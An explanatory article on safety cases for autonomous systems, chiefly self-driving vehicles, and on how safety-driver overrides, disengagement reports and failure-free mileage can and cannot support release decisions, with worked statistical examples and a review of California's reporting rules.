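# Safety cases for autonomous systems and the use of human override evidence in release decisions

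## What a safety case is and where human override enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants write safety cases, as do makers of military equipment and now developers of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems. An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control, but there is usually a person nearby, such as a safety driver in a test car (a trained person who monitors the system and can take over at once), a pilot, a technician beside a robot's stop button, or an operator in a control room.

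An intervention is any action by which such a person changes what the system is doing. An override is an intervention in which the person takes control from the system or countermands it. Developers record these events, and whoever must decide whether to release the system usually sees the records. What the records prove depends on which statement in the safety case they bear on, so it helps to know first how a safety case is built.

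### Origins and definition

Safety cases come from British regulation of offshore oil, nuclear power and defence. The company running an installation had to argue that it was safe, and the regulator examined the argument. Disasters did much to spread the idea. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, written for the robotaxi company Waymo, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) note that industries often did this kind of analysis only after a tragedy. They cite Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. AI developers have begun to propose safety cases for training frontier models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", and that November its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the company's new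 processes.

Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, which requires the argument and its evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a given application and environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), uses nearly the same wording, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible. The restriction to one application and one environment matters a great deal for autonomous systems because nobody can show that such a system is safe in general. For example, a developer can try to show that a shuttle bus is safe at low speed around one town centre, but that argument no longer holds if the same bus runs on a ring road.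 For road vehicles, engineers write the restriction down as an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

"Acceptably safe" is harder to define. Favarò and colleagues set out the chain of definitions in the vehicle standards. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Risk is unreasonable when a society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. To make this checkable, the developer picks an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target, a value that shows the criterion has been met. The criterion might be "no more injuries per kilometre than the buses this shuttle replaces", and the target might be an injury rate that the results of trials and simulation must stay below. Some risk will remain after all the safety measures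 are in place, and whoever approves a release accepts this residual risk on behalf of other people.

There is no settled benchmark for "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues note that the UK Law Commission offered the public three options for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause at-fault accidents, or safer than the average human driver. None won a majority. The York guidance assumes that an acceptable definition exists, which is reasonable for a manual on method but leaves others to define the most contestable term in the top claim.

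### Claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters

A claim is a statement that narrower claims or evidence must support. Aurora (2021), which develops self-driving trucks and cars, gives this example from its framework: "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." Test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments could serve as evidence for such a claim. Another company post, Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), describes evidence without a claim as "simply trivia". The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and a case needs all three parts.

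Aurora also separates product evidence, such as the result of a braking test, from process evidence, such as an audit showing that the test team followed its procedure with enough rigour and independence. An assessor needs the audit to know how far to trust the test result.

An assumption is a statement treated as true in the argument, such as that no delivery vans enter a pedestrian street after ten in the morning. Every ODD depends on such assumptions about when, where and in what conditions the system will run. Hawkins and colleagues warn that if the developer leaves something out, the system may encounter situations that nobody analysed, and the safety case offers no assurance about them.

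A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose a developer claims that a robot stops for people and offers 200 successful tests as evidence. A video of the robot striking a test dummy contradicts the claim. If all 200 tests used an adult-sized dummy, the claim may still be true, but the tests do not show that the robot stops for children. A careful author records both kinds of doubt, then answers them or narrows the claim. However, Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases have a reputation for collecting only favourable material.

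The full case is usually too large for an approver to read in full. Aurora admits that its framework is extensive and can be hard to digest, and one of the claims it quotes is numbered G1.4.1.4.2, several levels below the top. The approver works from a release dossier, which contains the safety case or a summary of it, test results, and the proposed operating limits. This matters particularly for override evidence, because a figure such as "twelve takeovers in 5,000 kilometres" fits easily on the dossier's first page, while the claim it bears on, and the doubts reviewers raised about it, may be in a part of the case that the approver never reads.

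### Two notations

Engineers commonly draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim appears as a "goal" in a rectangle. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Context, such as the ODD, sits to one side in a rounded box, and assumptions and justifications go in ovals. The evidence, which GSN calls "solutions", goes in circles at the bottom. A reader starts at the top and finds the support for each goal directly below it.

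Hawkins and colleagues use GSN throughout and make heavy use of assurance claim points, small black squares that mark where the diagram needs a separate argument for confidence. For example, a claim that the developer has dealt with every hazard on a list is worth little if the list is incomplete, so a black square on the list points to a second argument about how the developer found the hazards and who checked them.

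The other common form, claims-argument-evidence (CAE), has only the three kinds of element in its name. The claim is at the top, the evidence is at the bottom, and an argument between them states why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim. Content can be converted between the two notations with little loss. The practical difference is that a CAE author writes out the inference at each step, while a GSN author may connect a goal directly to its evidence and leave the reasoning unstated. A diagram is optional. Waymo, for example, keeps its claims in tables of ordinary language.

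### A driverless shuttle as an example

In an invented example, a small electric shuttle carries passengers round a fixed loop through a pedestrianised town centre with no driver on board. Hawkins and colleagues also use shuttles in some of their illustrations. A much simplified safety case for this shuttle might read as follows.

- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the loop without a driver.
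- Context: the ODD, which is the loop itself in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at no more than 15 km/h, among adults, children, cyclists and delivery carts.
- Strategy: argue separately about ordinary driving inside the ODD, about faults and departures from the ODD, and about trips that the shuttle cannot finish alone.
- Sub-claim 1: inside the ODD, the shuttle avoids collisions without human help.
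  - Evidence: track tests with dummies of several sizes, simulated scenarios, and the log of a six-month trial on the loop with a safety driver, including every override.
- Sub-claim 2: if a sensor fails or conditions leave the ODD, the shuttle slows down or stops safely, and if it does neither, an operator in the control room can stop it in time.
  - Evidence: tests with deliberately disabled sensors, tests of whether the shuttle recognises heavy rain, and timed drills with the operators.
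- Sub-claim 3: when the shuttle has stopped and cannot continue alone, staff get it moving or collect the passengers without creating a new danger.
  - Evidence: records of past requests for help, staffing plans, and tests of the radio link.
- Defeater, aimed at the evidence for sub-claim 1: during the trial the safety drivers braked whenever a child came near, so the log does not show what the shuttle would have done.

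The York guidance recommends that the ODD for a shuttle among pedestrians list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety. In the same guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe slowing down after a sensor failure as entering a reduced operating domain. In their example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may run only at low speed, using its short-range sensors, until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe. The safe stop in sub-claim 2 is a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue.

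The defeater challenges the trial log, which is probably the most expensive evidence in the case, but leaves open whether sub-claim 1 is true. The developer could respond with more track tests using a child-sized dummy, or with a counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had not braked. The developer could also shrink the ODD and keep the shuttle off the loop when schools open and close. Any of these might satisfy an assessor, but more kilometres of the same trial would not, because the drivers would still brake for children.

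### What the published frameworks ask for

Three documents set out what a case for an autonomous system should contain. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, explain why vehicle developers needed new ones. The established standard ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software that break. ISO 21448 deals with functions that fall short although nothing has broken. Mudunuri and colleagues judge the pair insufficient from SAE level 3 upwards, that is, from the point where the system performs the whole driving task. (At level 3 a person must still take over on request. At level 4 the system handles its own failures within its ODD.)

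A developer who follows UL 4600 builds the case around claims and has to cover the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. The standard includes guidance on autonomy functions, verification and validation, dependability, tool qualification and safety culture. For the shuttle, the developer would have to argue that the brakes are safe, that the simulator can be trusted and that the people running the trial report problems.

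ISO/TS 5083:2025 is an international technical specification for level 3 and 4 automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. According to the scope text published by BSI, the British standards body, it covers safety by design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment, and it outlines cybersecurity considerations. It applies to trucks and buses but not to motorcycles or mopeds. Mudunuri and colleagues describe the safety case under ISO 5083 as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments.

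ISO/TS 5083 excludes safety during development from its scope, and it counts verification and validation as part of development. The shuttle's six months with a safety driver therefore seem to fall outside its scope. The developer can use the trial's results as evidence for the finished product, but needs another argument that the trial itself was safe for the people on the street.

The York guidance, SACE, goes furthest into the human side. It applies to any autonomous system, and the examples range from cars and ships to insulin pumps. Version 1.1 appeared in July 2026. It takes the developer through eight stages:

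1. define the operating context;
2. identify hazardous scenarios;
3. specify a safe operating concept, meaning the behaviour that would deal with those scenarios;
4. derive safety requirements for each level of the design;
5. justify the design;
6. manage the failures that the design could introduce;
7. assure safety outside the operating context;
8. verify the result.

Each stage ends with a GSN pattern that the developer fills in. The top level of the argument has one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. The second claim covers planned periods of human control as well as accidental excursions. For the analysis in stage 7, Hawkins and colleagues define four states by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its operating domain, then examine the possible transitions between them. They rate a human takeover inside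 the domain as safe only if the handover succeeds and happens soon enough.

They also list what can go wrong when a system relies on a person. The operator may need more time than the situation allows. Monitoring is dull, and people do it badly over long periods. Skills fade when takeovers are rare. It may be unclear whether the human or the machine has authority. An operator who misreads a machine that is behaving safely may take control and make matters worse. A developer who names a human as a safety measure therefore has a lot to justify. SACE's activities stop at deployment, so the developer needs other guidance, such as ISO/TS 5083, on how to use evidence from the system in service.

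### Aurora's claim structure

Aurora published the top four levels of its claims in August 2021 and described them as the first such framework to cover both trucks and passenger cars. The top claim is "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Five principles divide it up:

- Proficient: the vehicle drives well enough, in normal conditions and in unusual ones. The design, engineering and testing work goes here.
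- Fail-safe: the vehicle detects faults and limits their effects.
- Continuously improving: the company collects field data, calculates safety indicators from it and looks for new risks.
- Resilient: the vehicle withstands misuse, attack and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company engages with the public and government, maintains a safety culture and accepts outside review.

The first two claims correspond roughly to the shuttle's first two sub-claims. The fifth includes public engagement, which does not directly change how a truck drives. Aurora includes this claim on the grounds that it cannot fully realise its top claim without the trust of the public and regulators, but that reasoning mixes permission to operate with safety. The fifth claim also covers safety culture and outside review, which affect whether anyone should believe the other four, so an assessor would probably want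 to keep that part. None of the five is specifically about human help. Aurora brings in people and off-board systems by applying the framework to the whole enterprise rather than just the vehicle.

Aurora uses the framework as a template and writes a separate safety case for each vehicle, setting and mode of operation. A test truck with a human operator on board needs the claim that only qualified operators can access the vehicle and its keys. Removing the operator makes that claim unnecessary and makes other claims relevant, so evidence Aurora gathered with an operator on board may not support the claims in the new case.

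### Three roles for an override

Take one event from the shuttle's trial. A child steps out from behind a delivery cart and the safety driver brakes.

The event can serve as evidence of how the shuttle would have behaved, which places it under sub-claim 1, for or against the shuttle's ability to drive itself. But the driver's action cut short the behaviour that the developer wanted to observe. The shuttle may have failed to detect the child, or it may have been about to brake half a second later. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar distinction when they analyse a decision, comparing what is in the machine's path with what the machine believes is there. The developer would need the shuttle's internal records to make that comparison here. The log is also one-sided, because it includes occasions when the driver acted but the shuttle had everything under control, and omits dangers that the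 driver failed to notice.

Aurora dismissed raw counts for a related reason, saying that miles driven and disengagements (occasions when automated driving ends during a trip) "do not necessarily provide support" for safety in any specific context. Aurora had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing against competitors who advertised their mileage. Its limited point still seems right, because a count with no ODD or claim attached is hard to use.

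The braking can also serve as a safeguard, part of the reason nobody came to harm. In that role it belongs in the separate argument that the trial was safe to run. The driverless case has its own human safeguard in sub-claim 2, the control-room operator who can stop the shuttle. Supporting this safeguard mostly requires evidence about people, namely whether the operator notices a problem and how quickly they react, but also evidence that the radio link holds. The safety driver's good record on board is weak evidence for any of this, because the operator works elsewhere and watches a screen.

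An example with invented numbers shows what happens when an approver confuses the two roles. Let *e* be the rate at which the shuttle makes errors that would end in a collision, and *m* the share of those errors that the safety driver fails to catch. The collision rate in the trial is *e* × *m*. If the shuttle makes one such error every 1,000 kilometres and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the trial will produce about one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Without the driver or any other safeguard, the rate is *e*, or one collision per 1,000 kilometres. This is a hundred times the trial rate with the same software, and the approver could not have predicted the increase from the trial's collision record alone.

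The third role, under sub-claim 3, is a continuing need for help in service. Suppose the shuttle learns to stop for the child but then waits behind the cart until someone in the control room confirms that the way is clear. This is remote assistance, in which a person gives advice or confirmation from a distance without directly steering or braking the vehicle. It is an intervention but not an override, because the machine keeps control. Waymo makes the same distinction. Its remote staff give the vehicle information and direction while the ADS performs the whole driving task, and the company says that it does not drive its cars remotely. Its safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including remote and roadside assistance. For the shuttle, the approver would want to know how often it requests help, how long passengers wait, and what happens if a network fault stops every vehicle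 on the loop at once.

The same records can support one of these claims and weaken another. A hundred well-timed takeovers are evidence that the safety driver is an effective safeguard, but unless most of them were unnecessary, they are also evidence against the shuttle's ability to drive alone. Once the driver leaves, only the evidence against the shuttle still applies to the driverless case. A fall in takeovers may mean that the shuttle has improved or that the drivers have stopped paying attention. Even if the shuttle has improved, the control-room operator in sub-claim 2 will get less practice at stopping it, so the developer may have to run the timed drills more often.

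## What statistics allow us to infer from interventions

A test fleet with no recorded deaths may have a safe system, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely. Telling the two apart takes hundreds of millions of miles, so developers look for evidence in more frequent events, chiefly interventions. These are harder to interpret because once a human intervenes, no one can observe what the system would have done otherwise.

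### Distance without a failure

Let *r* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. If the chance is the same in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next, then the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r* this is very close to exp(−*rn*). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* chooses *n* so that a vehicle with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

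exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies this calculation to road deaths. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Allowing for one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. More common events require much less driving. The report puts reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives just under 4 million miles.

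Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate, along with similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The criticism is fair in general but probably matters little here, since a fleet at the improved rate would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles. It does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

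"95% confidence" means that a vehicle worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this vehicle is safe is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else the assessor knows about the vehicle.

Aircraft engineers met the problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that testers with a single unit would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 units the wait was still 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, but they defended the target. Even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a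 fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. The requirement can therefore be reasonable even though nobody can confirm it by testing alone. The road target is looser. At 30 mph, the US death rate is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which makes the test very expensive rather than impossible.

All these figures assume that conditions stay constant, which they rarely do. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian method described below agreed that the assumption is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check. If a developer's mileage cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is too strong. In the same discussion, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, warned about the choice of human benchmark, for example when a developer compares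 driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. He also pointed out that a good overall rate can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

### Interventions as fractions of a collision

As with the shuttle, a supervised fleet's clean record reflects the combined performance of the vehicle and driver. To assess the vehicle alone, the analyst has to ask what would have happened without each of the driver's interventions.

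*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the difficulty of assessing a software monitor that checks a car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. When the monitor allows the movement, the recording of the next few seconds usually shows whether that was right. When it intervenes, it may change what happens in those seconds, so the analyst has to use data recorded before the intervention to work out what would have happened without it. The same difficulty arises when a person intervenes by pressing the pedal.

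One way to use such events is to count each intervention as a fraction of a collision. The estimated collision rate without the human is then

(*C* + Σ*pᵢ*) / *M*

where *C* is the number of collisions that occurred, *pᵢ* is the chance that intervention *i* prevented one, and *M* is the miles driven. An unnecessary takeover has a *pᵢ* of zero and adds nothing. If the safety driver's own takeover caused a collision that the vehicle would have avoided, the analyst should leave that collision out of *C*.

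We can check this estimate using the shuttle from the previous section. Over 100,000 kilometres it would have about one collision and 99 interventions with a *pᵢ* of 1, so the estimate is 100 collisions, which matches its true error rate of one per 1,000 kilometres. A less attentive driver would have had more collisions and fewer successful interventions, but the sum would on average be the same.

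Real interventions are less clear-cut. Suppose a test fleet drives 500,000 miles and has one collision and 200 interventions, which reviewers sort into three groups. The table gives low, best and high estimates of *pᵢ* for each group. All the numbers are invented.

| | Number | Low *pᵢ* | Best *pᵢ* | High *pᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 140 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Doubtful | 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
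| Urgent | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Σ*pᵢ* | | 6 | 14.4 | 32 |
| *C* + Σ*pᵢ* | | 7 | 15.4 | 33 |
| Miles per collision | | 71,000 | 32,000 | 15,000 |

The fleet had one collision in 500,000 miles. The best estimate for the vehicle alone is one in about 32,000 miles, with a range of 15,000 to 71,000 because of the reviewers' uncertainty. The low and high totals differ by 26 collisions, of which 14 come from the doubtful group. Only 5 come from the urgent group, which would get most of the attention in a review meeting. Reviewers with limited time would do better to study the doubtful cases, perhaps by replaying them in simulation.

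The two extremes apply only if every error goes the same way. If reviewers misjudge each event independently, many of the errors cancel in the sum. If one simulator produces all the values and its pedestrians are too nimble, *pᵢ* will be too low for every event involving a pedestrian, and adding more events will not correct the bias. The sum also depends on chance, because the fleet could have met different situations.

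Drivers sometimes fail to intervene when they should. For example, the driver looks away, the car cuts across a cyclist, and the cyclist swerves and avoids a collision. This event is missing from the sum because the driver did not intervene, and from *C* because there was no collision. In a long enough trial this would not matter much, since a known fraction of such lapses would end in collisions and be counted in *C*. In a short trial, *C* may be too low by chance. Suppose a video review finds twelve situations in which the driver should have intervened and did not, each with a 25% chance of a collision, and the one recorded collision happened in one of them. The expected number of collisions is three. Replacing the one recorded collision with three gives a total of 17.4, or one per 29,000 miles. Adding three to the one would count the same danger twice. The chance of seeing at most one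 collision in these twelve situations was about 16%, so a count this low would not be extraordinary. Interventions that happened but were never logged are a worse problem, because their *pᵢ* values are missing from the sum and more driving does not correct for that.

This approach lets us learn something useful about collisions from half a million miles, a tiny fraction of the distance needed to do the same for deaths. But the answer depends on the *pᵢ*, which are judgements or the output of a model. Estimating deaths requires a further assumption about how many of the prevented collisions would have been fatal.

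### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 275 million miles rests on the assumption that the assessor knows nothing about the vehicle except how far it has driven. But developers test the design in other ways before it reaches a public road. Bayesian inference takes account of this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents what the assessor believes before the road test, and updating it with the road test results.

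Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. When a test contains few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends it.

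1. The assessor chooses a claim, say that the death rate is no higher than the human rate *b* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and a required confidence *c*, say 95%.
2. The assessor states only the prior knowledge that evidence can support. There is an engineering goal, a rate ε that the developer tried to achieve, and a confidence θ that the vehicle achieved it. There is also a floor that no vehicle can beat, because a tyre may burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues put the floor at 10⁻¹⁵.
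3. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method considers all of them.
4. It updates with the test miles and keeps the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives for the claim.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has just two points. It puts weight θ on the goal ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *b*, so that the vehicle is unacceptable by the narrowest margin. A much worse vehicle would probably have failed during the test, while one that barely misses the target is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

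θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to *c* and solving for the distance gives, very nearly,

*n* = [ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (*b* − ε)

In the main example, the developer aimed for a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developer succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the 275 million required by the classical method. The formula gives the same mileage as the classical method when the assessor's prior confidence is about 50%.

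The formula also shows how strongly the result depends on the prior. At θ = 0.95 the required distance is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the prior knowledge gives no reason to favour rates below it. Readers of a dossier that uses this method should therefore examine the evidence for θ before the miles driven.

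The most promising source Zhao and colleagues suggest for that evidence is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which does not use machine learning and which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Among similar systems that passed similar verification, the proportion that turned out to be free of dangerous faults gives a starting value for θ. Failure-free simulation can raise that value, to the extent that the simulator is trustworthy. The assessor cannot also use the road miles in the test to support the prior, because that would count them twice. Zhao and colleagues say that more investigation is needed into how to justify priors strong enough for self-driving cars, and this seems to be the method's main weakness in practice. The mathematics is sound, but 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a very strong belief about a car that has not yet driven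 on a public road.

The method is easier to use where the target is less strict, such as for farm vehicles or machines in restricted areas. With a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, a claim of one per 1,000 and θ at 0.9, it requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the 3 / *r* rule.

Failures greatly increase the mileage the method requires. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, about sixteen times the classical figure. The method is also conservative only for the quantity the assessor chose. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound is not the worst prior for the expected failure rate, and that using one for the other gives an overly optimistic answer.

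Missing detail in the log can have the same effect. A monitor can fail by braking without need or by not braking when it should, and some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with less information can end up more confident. In their example, a monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know. If the prior knowledge allows that one kind of failure almost never happens, no amount of further testing restores confidence once that failure has been seen. To correct for missing detail, they calculate the result for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and use the lowest. The targets in the example are illustrative and do not correspond to any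 vehicle-level accident rate, but override logs can have the same problem, because a bare count of takeovers omits information that could have made the assessor less confident.

### Forecasting disengagements

Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend, which developers would like to extrapolate. Reliability growth models, which were designed for this, use the gaps between past failures to predict the next gap. This method relies on the assumption that each failure reveals a fault and that engineers fix it, so the gaps grow.

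In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tested eight such models on data from 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California, which included 528 disengagements. Because the published data were monthly totals, they generated random positions for the disengagements within each month. After each disengagement, the models predicted the median distance to the next. Most were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers then recalibrated the models, correcting each one using the errors in its earlier predictions. This removed much of the bias and brought most of the models into rough agreement, with a best estimate of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. One model remained an optimistic outlier.

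A manager planning a test programme can use the model to estimate how many disengagements to expect next month. Zhao and colleagues say it is not suitable for deciding whether the car is safe. A release decision needs a prediction of how the car will behave after its latest software change. That change may have made the car much worse, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure came sooner than forecast. A downward trend in disengagements over many updates does not show that each update improved the car.

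Even a perfect forecast of takeovers would not show how safe a system is, because takeovers include harmless events, leave out missed dangers and can become rarer simply because drivers pay less attention. Published fleet counts also have problems of definition. Zhao and colleagues leave open the possibility that a growth model could supply the prior for a conservative Bayesian argument, if analysts first removed the spurious events and added the missed ones, and if the model's most confident predictions had a good record. They note that researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

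The limits described in 1993 also apply to reliability growth models. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a growth model for six programs to aircraft-level reliability. For each program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that level would have taken at least 45,000 years.

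### When the software changes

Developers of self-driving vehicles update their software throughout a test programme, so much of the mileage in a release dossier may come from older versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. The reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

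However, discarding the old miles after every minor change is wasteful. Zhao and colleagues (2020) work out a middle course. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, and the other beliefs are as in the main example above. To reach 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers:

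- if φ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles;
- if φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million;
- if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed to test the old version from scratch because the old version had direct evidence that it met its engineering goal, which gave θ = 0.9. This calculation assumes no such evidence for the new version, only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who can justify a fresh θ for the new version may need less testing by starting again, and Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the two results.

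Past a certain point, more miles driven by the old version can increase the number the new version needs. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. If φ is below 100%, the small chance that the new version is worse eventually dominates the calculation.

A dossier that pools the miles from ten versions as one test assumes that φ was 100% at each of the nine updates. To support a high φ, Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated testing in simulators before release, libraries of regression tests (old situations that every new version must pass), and training methods that keep learning within safety constraints. They also say that no sound argument yet exists that every update makes the vehicle safer, and that such an argument may not be feasible. Recorded interventions may remain more useful as evidence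 after an update than mileage does, because the developer can replay the same situations with the new software.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either keeping all the old evidence or throwing it all away. In their example, a car has driven through the winter in one city and will run the same software in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving against 14% in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, a modest reduction in summer testing. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, adding the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving would add almost nothing. The assessor's 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous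 is also a judgement, and the paper leaves a firmer basis for it to future work.

It also leaves software updates to future work, although they are the more common problem. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to periods without significant updates or changes in the operating environment, unless the assessor uses a more general model that allows for the change. For an update, the 2020 calculation still shows most clearly how much evidence the earlier miles provide, but it needs a defensible value of φ.

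A developer can reduce the difficulty by claiming less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. Together with the other assurance evidence, those tests only had to support a claim about the first six months with a small number of aircraft. They could never have supported a claim about the type's whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. A robotaxi company can expand in the same way, but if it changes the software significantly between stages, it must again show how much of the earlier record applies to the new version.

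## Disengagement reports from road-testing fleets

Starting in 2014, companies that tested self-driving vehicles on California's public roads had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The Waymo data in the previous section came from these reports. The reports gave outsiders a rare look at how often safety drivers took over, and many readers used them to rank the companies. In April 2026, the DMV replaced the requirement with a narrower one.

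### What companies had to report

California wrote its testing rules in 2014. In May of that year, Autoblog (2014) reported that to get a permit, companies had to register every car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive driving course and carry $5 million in insurance. Permit holders also had to keep records of disengagements.

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, gave the legal definition of a disengagement. As the section stood in September 2024, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control". A similar safety condition applied to vehicles without a driver.

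Companies reported once a year. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), they gave the vehicle, date, location and cause of each disengagement, and each vehicle's autonomous mileage by month. Anyone studying the timing of events more closely had to make assumptions. The paper assumed that a car drove the same distance every day of the month.

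In practice the company decided which disengagements counted, because it had the driver's account and the vehicle's logs, and the words "safe operation requires" were open to wide interpretation. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* describes takeovers by the driver as cases where the driver thinks it is unsafe to continue. Apple proposed a stricter test in a letter to the DMV, reproduced in autoevolution's *Apple Asked the DMV in California to Change Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies*. It wanted to leave out "discretionary decisions", such as when a driver sees another vehicle approaching too quickly and takes over. That takeover would count if the test were whether the driver thought it was unsafe to continue.

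Apple also wanted to exclude disengagements that were part of a planned test, marked the end of a test, happened where the system hands over by design (such as construction zones), or came from software bugs or sensor dropouts that did not affect safe operation. Excluding the end of a test seems harmless, but excluding discretionary takeovers matters more. A good safety driver acts before the danger is certain, so many of the takeovers that prevent collisions will look discretionary afterwards.

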